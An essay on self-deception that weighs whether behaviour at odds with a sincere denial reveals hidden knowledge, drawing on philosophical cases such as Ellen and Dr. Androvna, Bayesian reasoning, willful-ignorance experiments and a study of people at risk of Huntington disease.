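# Behavioral evidence that people know what they sincerely deny

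## What it means to know a fact and sincerely deny it

People sometimes deny an unwelcome fact in apparent good faith while behaving as though they knew it. Philosophers and psychologists study such cases as self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her quiz and test results because, she explains, she knows she got everything right. Her grades are in fact poor, and when her teacher approaches her after class to discuss them, she hurries away. She leaves an email from the teacher about her performance unopened. The thought of reading it fills her with dread, though she seems calm and confident to everyone else.

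Some philosophers conclude that Ellen knows she is doing badly, whatever she says. They may be right, but she would behave in much the same way if she only suspected it. The difference matters when people help an AI system do something harmful. A deceived helper and a knowing one may both say afterwards, with equal conviction, that they had no idea, but a warning would probably have stopped the deceived helper and might not have stopped the other.

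### Belief, credence and suspicion

In philosophy, to believe something is to regard it as true. This takes no special conviction or reflection. People believe that they have heads, though they hardly ever think about it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing a claim also typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists some of the usual signs of belief: agreeing with the claim when asked, being surprised if it turns out false, and relying on it when making plans. Ellen plainly agrees that her grades are good, but it is much less clear whether a failing grade would surprise her.

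None of these signs is conclusive alone, because what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. An observer can't infer Ellen's beliefs from her unopened email without assuming something about what she wants, for instance that she cares more about getting through the day without bad news than about passing biology.

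To know something, a person must believe it and have good grounds for it, and it must be true, so a lucky guess does not count. Ellen might know that she is failing biology from the questions she could not answer and the look on her teacher's face. A vague bad feeling about the class would not be knowledge, even if it happened to be accurate.

Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most people's confidence is less precise than these numbers suggest. In *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception* (2012), the philosopher Kevin Lynch gives the example of a football fan who is fairly confident of a win. There may be no fact about whether his confidence is 0.7 or 0.8, though 0.8 clearly fits him better than 0.2. Philosophers disagree about where on the scale belief begins. Alfred Mele, in *Real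 self-deception* (1997), treats believing as having a credence above 0.5, which is crude but convenient.

To suspect something is to think there is a real chance that it is true, without believing it. Suppose Ellen's credence that she is passing is 0.7 and her credence that she is failing is 0.3. By Mele's rule, she believes that she is passing, and she reports her belief correctly when she says so. But a 0.3 credence that she is failing is enough to make an email from the teacher frightening.

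A denial is sincere when the speaker does not experience it as a lie, which leaves open whether she knows the unwelcome fact she denies. Self-deception is coming to hold or affirm a welcome falsehood, against the evidence, because of a motive. Philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that. Mele offers four conditions that he considers sufficient: the belief is false, the person's motives bias how she handles the relevant evidence, this biased handling causes the belief in the normal way, and the evidence she has favors the opposite conclusion. None of these conditions requires her to believe the truth at any level. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, Mele (2012) added two conditions for a stricter version, one of which is that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that her welcome belief is false.

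### Five states behind one denial

Suppose Ellen is failing biology but tells a friend that it is going fine. At least five states of mind could produce that answer.

She may be lying. According to Neil Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013), a liar believes the contrary of what she communicates, so her denial would not be sincere. Her behavior should then change with her audience. She tells her parents that her marks are good, but when she is alone she has good reason to open the email, because she needs to find out how bad things are and how long her parents will keep believing her. She probably also looks up the deadline for dropping the course.

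Ellen may have made an honest error. Perhaps a classmate read her the wrong line of the grade sheet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sam, who mishears a weather forecast and tells Joan that the day will be sunny. Both are wrong, but their wishes didn't cause the error. If Ellen has made this kind of error, she opens the email because she expects nothing bad from it, and she stops to talk when her teacher calls. The news surprises her, and she accepts it.

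Ellen's wish to do well may have biased her belief without her holding any contrary belief. Mele describes several ways this can happen. An author whose paper was rejected decides that the referees misunderstood him. A student, Sid, thinks a classmate who refuses to date him is playing hard to get. A girl whose father has died lingers over photographs of herself with him, avoids her memories of him going off to play ball with her brothers, and comes to believe that he loved her most. None of these people had to believe the unwelcome truth first, so they should act on the welcome belief even when a mistake would have serious consequences. In Van Leeuwen's example, a businesswoman with a failing company takes out a loan because she expects profits soon. If Ellen is like them, she will sign up for the advanced biology course. She may well leave her marks unread, since people tend to turn away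 from unpleasant things, but if she reads a bad one she will find fault with the test.

Belief mixed with suspicion produces less consistent conduct. Lynch imagines a patient, unsure whether she will survive an illness, who draws up a detailed will and also books a summer holiday. Both acts are sensible because she thinks she might die and might live. In a similar case from the philosophical literature, Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist, believes that she does not have cancer but makes a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that hint at a departure. Mele explains that she thinks there is a significant chance she has it. Ellen would do everything she does in the original story even if she only suspected that she had failed. She would dread the email, leave it unopened and sincerely say that she is doing well. But she would not treat failure as settled, so she might check the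 dates for retaking the exam while keeping her place in the advanced course.

Some evidence suggests that this mixture is common. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, the only readers the claim threatened personally, found it less convincing than the others did. But Lynch points out that the gap was small. The averages were about 3 against 3.5 on a six-point scale of conviction, and 5.6 against 6.72 on a nine-point scale in a later replication. The women's wishes lowered their confidence in the bad news only a little, so they could still worry about it. These are group averages, and some of the women may have dismissed the article altogether, but the results fit doubt better than they fit the untroubled false belief usually found in philosophers'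 stories.

The remaining possibility is hidden knowledge, in which Ellen knows that she is failing and acts on that knowledge without being aware that she has it. We would then expect her to avoid exactly the things that would confront her with the truth, and to act on the truth once denying it has serious consequences. Lynch discusses an example of the second behavior from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. A man who denies that he is terminally ill gets the chance to take a drug that would cure the illness but harm anyone who did not have it, and he takes it. Gendler and Lynch infer that he really thought he was ill, because he risked nothing by telling people he was well but could have died if he refused the drug.

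That inference is weaker than it looks, because even a mild suspicion that he is ill could make taking the drug sensible. Suppose that dying would be ten times as bad for him as the harm the drug does to a healthy person. Taking the drug then makes sense if he puts the chance of illness above 1 in 11.

Some people know a truth and only partly hide it from themselves. Lynch, following the philosopher John Longeway, calls avoiding the thought of something one knows "escapism". One of Lynch's examples is a balding man who says he is not bald, combs his hair over the bald patch and refuses to let his wife touch it. Whether such a man is sincere depends on what he is thinking as he speaks, which others cannot observe directly.

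### The paradox of contradictory beliefs

Hidden knowledge is the hardest of the five states to make sense of. When one person deceives another, the deceiver normally knows that a claim is false and the victim believes that it is true. If Ellen plays both parts, she has to believe both that her grades are bad and that they are good. Philosophers call this the static paradox of self-deception, because it seems impossible to believe a thing and its opposite at the same time with full awareness. The related dynamic paradox is about how she could deceive herself at all, since she would have to know what she was doing to carry out the deception, and knowing it would keep her from being deceived.

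The static paradox is that Ellen would have to believe both that she is passing and that she is failing. By Mele's rule, she would need a credence above 0.5 in each, but the two cannot coherently add up to more than 1. She could believe she is passing and suspect she is failing without this problem, since credences of 0.7 and 0.3 describe a single state of doubt. The psychologist Keith Gibbins, commenting on Mele's paper, thought that partial belief of this kind removed the whole puzzle. Mele replied that a credence of 0.1 in something is not a belief in it. Otherwise, he said, weather reports would often leave him believing both that it was going to rain and that it was not.

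Theorists have two main responses. The deflationary view, which Mele defends, drops the comparison with deliberate deception and explains self-deception by motivated bias, with no hidden true belief. People can deceive others by accident, as Mele did when he mistakenly told his son that some keys were on a desk. The dual-belief view holds that the person has both beliefs but is unaware of one. Believing a claim and separately believing its opposite differs from believing both in a single thought, and some cognitive scientists think that people store beliefs in separate fragments. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such a model, in which a change to one belief need not alter a related belief stored elsewhere. Ellen could keep her idea of herself as a good student in one fragment and her memory of the last quiz in another. The contradiction alone would not make her self-deceived,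 because one of the beliefs must also be in some way hidden from her, as the philosopher Risto Hilpinen observes.

Two psychologists turned the dual-belief view into a standard for experiments. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, in *Self-deception* (1979), proposed four criteria, which they considered individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. The person holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. The person holds them at the same time.
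3. The person is not aware of holding one of them.
4. A motive determines which belief stays out of awareness.

The two beliefs must be held at the same time, which excludes a student who was confident in March and had given up by May. The person must also be unaware of one of the beliefs, which excludes a liar, who knows what she believes, and must have a motive for being unaware, which excludes lapses of attention. Experimenters have the most trouble showing that there are two beliefs at all, because they need evidence of a belief that the subject cannot report. In experiments on whether people recognize recordings of their own voices, Gur and Sackeim inferred one belief from what people said and the other from their bodily responses at the same moment. Other researchers adopted their definition.

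Sackeim and Gur later replied to Mele in *Flavors of self-deception* (1997). They accepted that weaker forms of self-deception exist, and that nobody had a valid way to detect any form outside tightly constrained experiments. They cared about the strong form because even rare cases in normal people would have large consequences for theories of consciousness.

### How much a piece of behavior proves

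Bayesian epistemology is the study of how credences should change with evidence (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One of its basic tools is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of behavior is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of students who know they are failing leave the teacher's email unopened, as do 50% of those who suspect it and 10% of those who honestly believe they are doing well. Leaving the email unopened then favors knowledge over honest belief by 60 to 10, or 6 to 1, but favors knowledge over suspicion by only 60 to 50, or 1.2 to 1.

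If an observer starts out thinking the three states equally likely, then after seeing the unopened email they should put the chance of knowledge at 50%, suspicion at 42% and honest belief at 8%. The chance of knowledge has risen from a third to a half, nearly all of it because honest belief has become so much less likely. The observer can hardly tell any better than before whether Ellen knows or merely suspects.

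More emails of the same kind would not help much. If each one counted as independent evidence, two would favor knowledge over honest belief by 36 to 1, but it would take thirteen to favor knowledge over suspicion by even 10 to 1. They are not independent, because a student who ignores one message from her teacher will probably ignore the next for the same reason. A single act would also favor knowledge over suspicion by 10 to 1 if 60% of the students who know would do it, but only 6% of those who suspect.

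## Does behavior at odds with words reveal a hidden belief?

Dr. Androvna, the cancer specialist who sincerely denies having cancer but writes a will and unusually effusive farewell letters, comes from a 1988 paper by the philosopher Amélie Rorty. It is tempting to conclude that she knows she is dying. The reasoning behind that conclusion has four steps:

1. Androvna sincerely denies that she has cancer.
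2. Her other behavior, the will and the letters, is what we would expect from someone who believed she had it.
3. The best explanation of that behavior is that she does believe it.
4. So she believes that she has cancer, although she is not aware of believing it.

People often reason this way. A doctor who sees a fever and a stiff neck may infer meningitis because it explains both better than any alternative. The inference fails if another explanation is just as good, so the argument depends almost entirely on step 3.

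The will is weak evidence on its own, since healthy people write wills too. The letters are stronger evidence because they are out of character. But Androvna's sincere denial is evidence against a hidden belief, because the obvious explanation for it is that she believes she is well. Anyone who concludes that she believes she has cancer has to explain how she could still mean what she says.

### Believing one thing and sincerely saying another

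Robert Audi's explanation is that people can sincerely say things they don't believe. As Mele describes this view in Pedrini's collection *Philosophy of Self-Deception* (2012), self-deceived people have an unconscious true belief and sincerely affirm the opposite without believing it. Androvna would then know unconsciously that she has cancer, but tell herself and everyone else that she was well, without feeling that she was lying. She would sound just like someone who believed it, because affirming a claim is a large part of what believers normally do.

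Kent Bach focuses on what people think rather than on what they believe. A belief can guide someone without coming to mind. In his example, a person looking for her glasses doesn't check the refrigerator, though the thought that they aren't in there never occurs to her. Normally a belief does come to mind when the subject comes up, and self-deceivers work to prevent that. *Self-deception as affective coping* (Lauria, Preissmann and Clément, 2016) applies Bach's idea to Mary, whose husband comes home late with lipstick on his collar. She can decide that the stain proves nothing, turn her attention elsewhere, or picture him being faithful whenever the suspicion occurs to her. Bach's account doesn't require Mary to believe the truth, only that the thought keeps returning and she keeps pushing it away.

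Tamar Gendler argues in *Self-Deception as Pretense* (2007) that self-deceived people make believe the welcome claim is true, often while believing it is false. The pretense feels vivid to them and guides much of what they do, as a belief would. On this account, Androvna could accept invitations for next year as part of a fantasy of being well, and write her will because she believes she is ill. Gendler limits the account to the "cleanest and most interesting cases", in a passage that Doggett quotes in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*.

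Lauria and colleagues object that pretense does not explain why self-deceivers are anxious, since people can pretend to be tigers without being troubled by knowing that they are not. But Gendler can easily answer this objection when the person also believes the unwelcome truth. Someone who believes she is dying has reason to be anxious even while she pretends otherwise.

Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández think that self-deceivers are mistaken about what they themselves believe. In their view, Androvna believes that she has cancer, but she also falsely believes that she believes she is well. When a friend asks, she sincerely reports what she thinks she believes, but she acts on what she actually believes. Similarly, a manager may think he believes that women make equally good engineers, and still turn down every woman who applies.

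None of these philosophers has to say that Androvna holds two contradictory beliefs. She can believe that she has cancer while affirming, imagining or seeming to herself to believe that she does not. So the case for a hidden belief could succeed even if the dual-belief view is wrong and the static paradox has no solution.

### Mele's reply

Mele rejects step 3. In his example, Sam's wife Sally has begun coming home late about two nights a week and finding excuses to leave the house after dinner. A close friend tells Sam that people have seen her at a theater with a Mr. Jones. Sam still believes she would never have an affair. Some philosophers say that men like Sam sincerely vouch for their wives but treat them with distrust. Mele does not know whether this is true, but he argues that even if it is, such a husband may believe his wife is faithful and also think there is a significant chance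 that he is wrong.

Mele later gave the same answer about Androvna, and it explains well why she writes a will. If dying without a will would be fifty times as bad for her as the trouble of writing one, she should write it if she sees more than a 2% chance of needing it soon. The letters require a stronger suspicion, because she will have alarmed her friends for nothing if she turns out to be healthy. But if she thinks she has a one in three chance of dying soon, she still has good reason to tell people that she loves them.

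This explanation also accounts for her denial. She says she is well because she believes it. We don't need to add an unconscious belief and then explain why it stays unconscious. She could still have such a belief, but her behavior gives us little reason to think she does.

Mele's conditions for self-deception do not require knowledge of the truth either. Androvna would meet his original four conditions if her motives led her to misread evidence of cancer and so believe falsely that she is well. To meet the two he added in 2012, she must also consciously see a significant chance that she has cancer, and she must have reached her belief by "reflective, critical reasoning" that she wrongly thinks she directed properly. Mele considers anyone who meets all six conditions to be self-deceived.

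Both additions respond to critics. Audi, Bach and Funkhouser had all argued that self-deception requires some kind of inner conflict, though they disagreed about which kind. Mele disagreed with all three. He thought that an author who calmly persuades himself that the referees misunderstood his paper is self-deceived, and so is a bigot who never feels any doubt. But he still added the condition about a significant chance, which guarantees some conflict, because he was looking only for sufficient conditions.

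The condition about reasoning comes from an example by Dion Scott-Kakures. A hungry cat mistakes a noise for the sound of food falling into her bowl and runs to the next room. Her desire has distorted what she perceives, but it would be odd to call her self-deceived, since she did no reasoning. Fernández objects that the condition would also exclude people who never reflect on their reasons. That would be a serious problem for a definition of self-deception, but Mele's list only states what is sufficient for it, so people who don't meet the condition may still be self-deceived.

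If Mele is right about these conditions, Androvna's self-deception does not prove that she knows the truth. She could meet all six conditions while holding a false belief and only suspecting the truth.

In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić argues that Mele's account mistakes error for deception. He objects that Sid, the student who decides that a classmate who won't date him is playing hard to get, has misread the evidence and believes what he takes to be true. Krstić compares him to a man in J. L. Austin's example who shoots his neighbor's donkey, believing it is his own. The man has made a mistake, and people do not deceive anyone by making mistakes. Krstić proposes instead that people deceive themselves when their behavior has the function of misleading and helps to mislead them, whether or not they intend it.

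On Krstić's view, whether Androvna is deceiving herself would depend on what her evasions are for. If she skips her checkups because that keeps her feeling safe and well, she may be deceiving herself, whereas Sid may not be. But this would not tell us whether she knows the truth, because behavior can have the function of misleading without any such knowledge behind it. A moth with spots that look like eyes, for example, misleads birds without believing anything.

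### Cases of deep conflict

Defenders of hidden belief reply that suspicion explains only the mild cases. When a person's actions are seriously at odds with her words, they say, we are justified in attributing the unwelcome belief to her. Suppose Androvna also stops taking new patients, gives away her books and finds a guardian for her children, while still telling everyone that she is in perfect health. A mild suspicion would hardly lead her to do all that. Some of these philosophers also say that Mele has described self-delusion instead of self-deception, because the people in his examples seem to believe the falsehood wholeheartedly.

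According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele replies that his critics still have to explain why a person who sincerely says that she is well does not believe it to at least some degree, and why suspicion or doubt could not produce the same behavior. The version of Androvna who gives away her books makes it harder for Mele to attribute her behavior to suspicion, since the suspicion would have to be very strong. Androvna is an invented character, though, and a philosopher can give her whatever behavior the argument requires. Her case can illustrate what deep conflict would look like, but we need observation to learn whether real people behave this way while sincerely denying the truth.

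Defenders of hidden belief also cite behavior that an unconscious belief doesn't easily explain. Lauria and colleagues discuss a father who has deceived himself into believing that his son is good at mathematics, but who hires a mathematics tutor for him. An unconscious belief might explain a flinch or a habit, but it is harder to see how it could lead someone to find a tutor and agree on a fee, which takes conscious thought. Writing a will takes conscious thought too, since Androvna has to list what she owns, decide who should get it and imagine herself dead. If she is hiding the diagnosis from herself, she needs some other reason for doing this, perhaps that every sensible adult should have a will, whereas a conscious suspicion would itself give her a reason.

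Lauria and colleagues think the father is a problem for Mele as well, because on Mele's view the father has only the flattering belief. That seems unfair to Mele, who allows the father to suspect that his son is struggling. Lauria and colleagues suggest that the father might have two conscious credences, 0.7 that his son is good at mathematics and 0.3 that he is not. This is very close to what Mele says.

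Kevin Lynch raises a different objection. If Androvna knows that she has cancer and merely says or pretends that she does not, nobody has deceived her. She knows the facts and is avoiding thinking about them, which Longeway calls escapism. So if the argument from her behavior succeeds, it shows that she was never self-deceived.

Lynch's objection is strongest against Audi and Gendler. Funkhouser and Fernández can reply that Androvna is deceived about what she believes. In a later book, Funkhouser suggested that the dispute is partly about which cases are typical and which are interesting. Whether we call Androvna self-deceived or an escapist makes little difference to someone who wants to find out what she knew. But the objection does mean that the more convincingly her behavior shows that she knew, the less reason there is to think that she had fooled herself.

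### No settled belief

Sophie Archer rejects the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that Androvna believes something definite about her health. She argues that everyday psychology includes many other states, such as hope, suspicion, doubt and anxiety, and that these are enough to explain the standard cases. Androvna might hope that she is well and fear that she is not, without believing either. This easily explains the will and the letters. The denial is harder to explain, because someone who only hopes that she is well would normally say "I hope so" if she were being honest. Archer's account fits best when the person is vague or changes the subject rather than flatly saying that she does not have cancer.

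Others think the question of what Androvna believes has no definite answer. José Eduardo Porcher, whose paper appears in Pedrini's collection, argues that we cannot accurately describe self-deceived people as believing either claim. He draws on Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between" believing, in which a person has some but not all of the dispositions that make up a belief. Funkhouser, who had earlier attributed the unwelcome belief to self-deceivers, wrote in 2009 that in some cases of deep conflict it is "genuinely indeterminate what they believe". This suggests that we may be least able to say confidently that a person has a hidden belief when their words and behavior clash most sharply.

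Chan and Rowbottom (2019) think a self-deceiver's credences rise and fall. They describe a husband who is confident that his wife is faithful until he finds evidence that she may not be. The shock of losing that confidence makes him realize how much he wants her to be faithful. In his despair he turns to signs of her love and ends up more confident than the evidence justifies. At every stage he gives some credence to both possibilities, and the amounts change with his mood and what he attends to.

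If Androvna is like this, steps 1 and 2 of the argument may describe her at different times. She could write her letters at two in the morning, when she puts the chance of cancer at 0.7, and then at breakfast, when she puts it at 0.1, tell a colleague that she is fine. She believes at night that she is ill but no longer believes it by breakfast, so her denial is sincere and there is no hidden belief behind it. An observer who learned about the letters and the denial a week later could easily infer a single conflicted state that she was never in.

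### Unconscious goals

In 2016 Funkhouser and David Barrett offered a different kind of evidence for hidden knowledge. They argued that strategic, flexible unconscious processes produce some self-deception, and that these processes need to retain some of the truth. Suppose Androvna skips a checkup, changes the subject when a colleague mentions her weight, and asks her partner to deal with letters from the hospital. A fixed habit, such as never opening mail, would protect her only from the letters. Because each evasion suits its circumstances, she seems to be unconsciously keeping track of what she must avoid.

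Funkhouser and Barrett cited psychological research to argue that people can deceive themselves unconsciously. Paul Doody soon replied that this evidence does not establish that kind of self-deception. The research most relevant to the dispute includes work by John Bargh, Ran Hassin and others on goals that people pursue without being aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this work controversial.

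Many studies in this field use priming, in which researchers expose people to a cue and then test whether it influences what they do next. In 2001 Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had seen words such as "strive" and "attain" did better at a demanding task than people who had seen neutral words. Christine Harris and colleagues repeated this research in 2013 in two experiments, with 98 and 66 participants, and found no effect in either. However, in a 2016 meta-analysis of 133 studies of priming with words, Evan Weingarten and colleagues found a small average effect on behavior, about a third of a standard deviation.

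Even a large and reliable effect would not do much to explain Androvna's case. It would show that people can try harder at a task without knowing what prompted them to, which is very different from hiding a belief from themselves. Androvna also doesn't need to know that she has cancer to avoid bad news flexibly. She only needs to know where bad news would come from, and a doctor who merely suspects that she has cancer knows that such news could come from checkups, remarks about her weight and letters from the hospital.

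### What suspicion could not explain

Mele ended his 1997 paper by challenging readers to produce convincing evidence of someone who believes a claim and its opposite at the same time. Anyone who thinks Androvna has a hidden belief that she is ill, whether or not she also believes she isn't, faces a similar challenge. They need to point to behavior that would be unlikely in someone who only suspected the truth.

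The best evidence comes from acts that would leave her much worse off if she were well. Suppose her pension fund offers her $100,000 now in exchange for her pension, which would be worth $500,000 to her if she lived to a normal age but nothing if she died of cancer this year. If she accepts, she gains $100,000 if she has cancer and loses $400,000 if she does not. Accepting therefore makes financial sense only if she puts the chance of cancer above 80%, which is much more than a suspicion. She had much less to lose by making her will, so it was very weak evidence. Accepting the offer is informative only if she understands it and has no other pressing need for cash.

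What she leaves undone also matters. People who are unsure tend to prepare for both possibilities, like Lynch's patient who makes a will and books a summer holiday. If Androvna arranges every detail of her affairs and lets every plan beyond the spring lapse, she is behaving more like someone who considers the question settled.

Her reaction to proof, such as a colleague showing her a scan with an unmistakable tumor, would also help show whether she already knew about the cancer or only suspected it. If she had only suspected it, she would now have a great deal to rearrange. If she already knew, most of her practical arrangements should already be in place, though she might be just as upset because she could no longer avoid the thought.

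She would have to do all of this while she sincerely believed her own denial, or at least did not experience it as a lie. She would also sell her pension and cancel her summer plans if she secretly knew her diagnosis, or if her confidence had collapsed for a week. An observer would need to ask about her health on the day she signed the papers, and would need some reason to trust her answer, such as a private diary entry from the same day saying she was well.

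## Avoiding the evidence

Ellen, the student who says she is doing well in biology, avoids news of her grades, for instance by leaving her teacher's email unopened, but she does nothing as costly as selling a pension. Some people would conclude from her avoidance alone that she knows her grades are bad. They would reason that she has avoided everything that would show her the grades, and that a person can avoid only what she already believes is there.

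The second half of that argument is weak. A driver who leaves the highway just before a speed camera may know it is there, but a driver who has only heard that there might be one will take the same exit. Like Dr. Androvna, Ellen only needs to know where bad news would come from to avoid it.

### What counts as avoidance

Ellen might also leave the email unopened without being afraid of it. If she gets eighty emails a day and missed this one, she would read it if a friend pointed it out. If she saw it but didn't want to log in to the university's slow website, she would read it if logging in were less trouble. If her biology grade no longer matters to her because she has decided to switch to history, she wouldn't care whether the news was good or bad. She is avoiding the evidence only if she leaves the email unopened because of what it might say, so that she would open it at once if she were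 sure the news was good.

Researchers who study patients use a similar definition. In *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) count as avoidance any behavior meant to prevent or delay getting information that is available but potentially unwanted. Because the information only has to be potentially unwanted, people can avoid it without believing that it is bad. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced on the condition that the result for one gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, stayed hidden. He set this condition before anyone could have told him the result.

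Offer and colleagues pooled data on more than 560,000 people in 25 countries and found that about 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. Avoidance was more common among people who felt overwhelmed by information, distrusted the medical system, doubted their ability to manage their health or feared others would judge them. A person can feel all of this without believing she is ill.

Observers often find it hard to tell whether someone is avoiding information. Refusing an appointment is visible, but a patient can also avoid news by not asking a question, and an observer then has to guess why. According to *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child*, clinicians sometimes mistake avoidance for a sign of denial, when it may be a way of coping.

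### A game in which nobody can know

Willful ignorance is declining easily available information in order not to have to act on it. If Ellen read the email, she might have to study every evening or drop the course. Economists study this behavior with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. The player chooses between two options, A and B, which pay money to her and to another participant. She knows that A pays her $6 and B pays her $5. She also knows that the other person will get either $1 or $5, but not which option pays which. There are two equally likely versions:

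| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the other person | $6 for her, $5 for the other person |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the other person | $5 for her, $1 for the other person |

In version 1, choosing A gets the player an extra dollar but costs the other person four. In version 2, A is better for both of them. Before choosing, the player can click a button for free to find out which version she is in. In the original experiment, 44% of players chose without clicking.

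These players could not have known which version they were in, because nothing they had seen favored either one. A sensible player would have had a credence of 0.5 that A would hurt the other person, which falls just short of belief by Mele's rule. If any of the 44% were avoiding the answer, then people can avoid learning a fact without already knowing or even believing it.

Not clicking is a good excuse only for a player who doesn't know what the other person would get. A player who had already seen that A would leave the other person with $1 could hardly defend herself by saying that she never pressed the button. Ellen's situation is different because she took the quizzes and may remember how they went. The game shows that her avoidance could look the same if she didn't know her grades, but it doesn't show that she doesn't know them.

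### How much of it is deliberate

The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment designed to control for other explanations. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this kind and found that 40% of participants avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters gave people the information. Linh Vu, the lead author, described this as a drop from 55% to 39% in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

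It is less clear why people didn't look. Vu points out that participants who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to share than participants who got the facts without asking. She argues that if distraction or confusion explained all the ignorance, generous people would have been no more likely to look than selfish ones. She concludes that some participants stayed ignorant at least partly because they wanted an excuse.

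Her argument shows that distraction was not the only cause, but some people may have skipped the button because they meant to take the $6 whatever it revealed. They can't be the whole explanation either, since their ignorance would not have made sharing less common. A mixture of distracted and indifferent people could explain both findings, even if nobody wanted an excuse. Suppose there are 100 players, 55 of whom would share if they knew that taking the $6 would leave the other person with $1. Sixteen of the 55 don't notice the button and take the $6. Of the other 45, 24 also skip it, some because they don't notice it and some because they don't care. Then 40 players have stayed ignorant and 39 have shared. Of the 60 who looked, 65% have shared, which is 10 points more than the original 55%. This is close to what Vu and colleagues found.

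Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated these motives by running the usual game alongside a version in which the player's own payoff went to a stranger. A player dividing money between two strangers has no selfish choice to excuse, so if she doesn't look, she must have some other reason. Across six studies, 62% to 73% of participants avoided the information in the usual game, and 41% to 56% still avoided it when they had nothing to gain. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to people's concern for their image, mostly in their own eyes. By this measure, excuse-seeking explained only 14% to 34% of the avoidance, depending on the study.

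In another variation, both payoffs went to the player herself, and clicking the button would have told her which option paid more. A player could expect to earn $1.05 if she clicked and at most 90 cents if she did not, but 55% did not click. They had no obvious unwelcome fact to avoid, so laziness, inattention and confusion are more likely explanations. Indifference to other people seems to have played a smaller part, because when participants knew that one option was better for both people, 97% chose it.

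The layout of the game also had a large effect on avoidance. Exley and Kessler first let players skip the information by choosing A or B. When they made players say whether they wanted to see it, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, describe a similar experiment from 2014, in which ignorance fell sharply when players had to make an active choice and fell further when the game revealed the information by default. Across the 14 published studies for which they had figures, the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Some studies, including one in Norway and others involving donations or trust, did not find the kind of effect Dana and colleagues reported.

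Some of the ignorance is clearly deliberate. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which people were uninformed by default but readily informed themselves once ignorance no longer gave them an excuse, and others in which people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money. A few people avoid learning the payoffs so that they won't be tempted to be less generous, rather than to excuse selfishness.

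If someone only fails to look at evidence, an observer should first suspect that she didn't notice it or didn't bother to look. Ellen's dread makes these explanations unlikely, but she seems calm to everyone else, so her classmates have little reason to rule them out.

### People at risk of Huntington disease

People with a parent who has Huntington disease have much more at stake than the few dollars players can win or lose in these games. Huntington is an incurable degenerative brain disease. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients die about 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, a blood test has been available that shows with certainty whether a person carries the mutation.

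Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. Over the next ten years, about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before they had any signs of the disease. Asked why they had not taken it, 60% said that a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason. Only 20% said the same of the cost and 8% of the time it took, so being too busy does not explain why most of them went untested.

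Offer and colleagues give a much lower figure for Huntington disease, with about 40% avoiding information. Their figure is probably lower partly because it counts what people say they would do, and more people say they want genetic tests than take them.

Someone at risk who has no symptoms is in much the same position as a player in the game, because she knows there is an even chance of bad news but can't know the answer. People who have begun to show signs of the disease might know they carry the mutation, or at least have good reason to believe it. Investigators in the study regularly examined participants for involuntary movements and other signs, but did not tell them the results. They also asked participants how likely they thought they were to carry the mutation. People with few signs put the chance at about 40% on average. People whose signs made the disease at least 99% certain put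 it at only 52%, and 11% of them said there was no chance.

If these people secretly knew the truth, we would expect it to affect their plans. Oster and colleagues compared them with people who were certain about their status. In any given year, people who knew they carried the mutation were about 5 percentage points more likely to retire than people who knew they did not, and about 18 points more likely to report a major change in their finances. They were also more likely to get divorced, change their leisure activities or have a pregnancy, though the pregnancy result comes from a very small sample. Untested people who were unsure of their status behaved like people who knew they did not carry the mutation.

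This was largely true even of those whose signs put their chance of having the mutation above 90%. This group was about 3 percentage points more likely to retire than known non-carriers, compared with about 6 points for known carriers. The group did not differ significantly from non-carriers on the other four measures. Perhaps a few of them knew or strongly suspected the truth, or early symptoms had made it harder for them to work. But most were not planning their lives around the disease, which counts against the idea that they secretly knew they were carriers.

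Their behavior was more optimistic than their words. Someone who says she has a 50% chance of a fatal disease, but plans as if she had no risk, is the reverse of Dr. Androvna's case. If we always trusted actions over words, we would have to say that these people secretly believed they were healthy, even though many of them were not.

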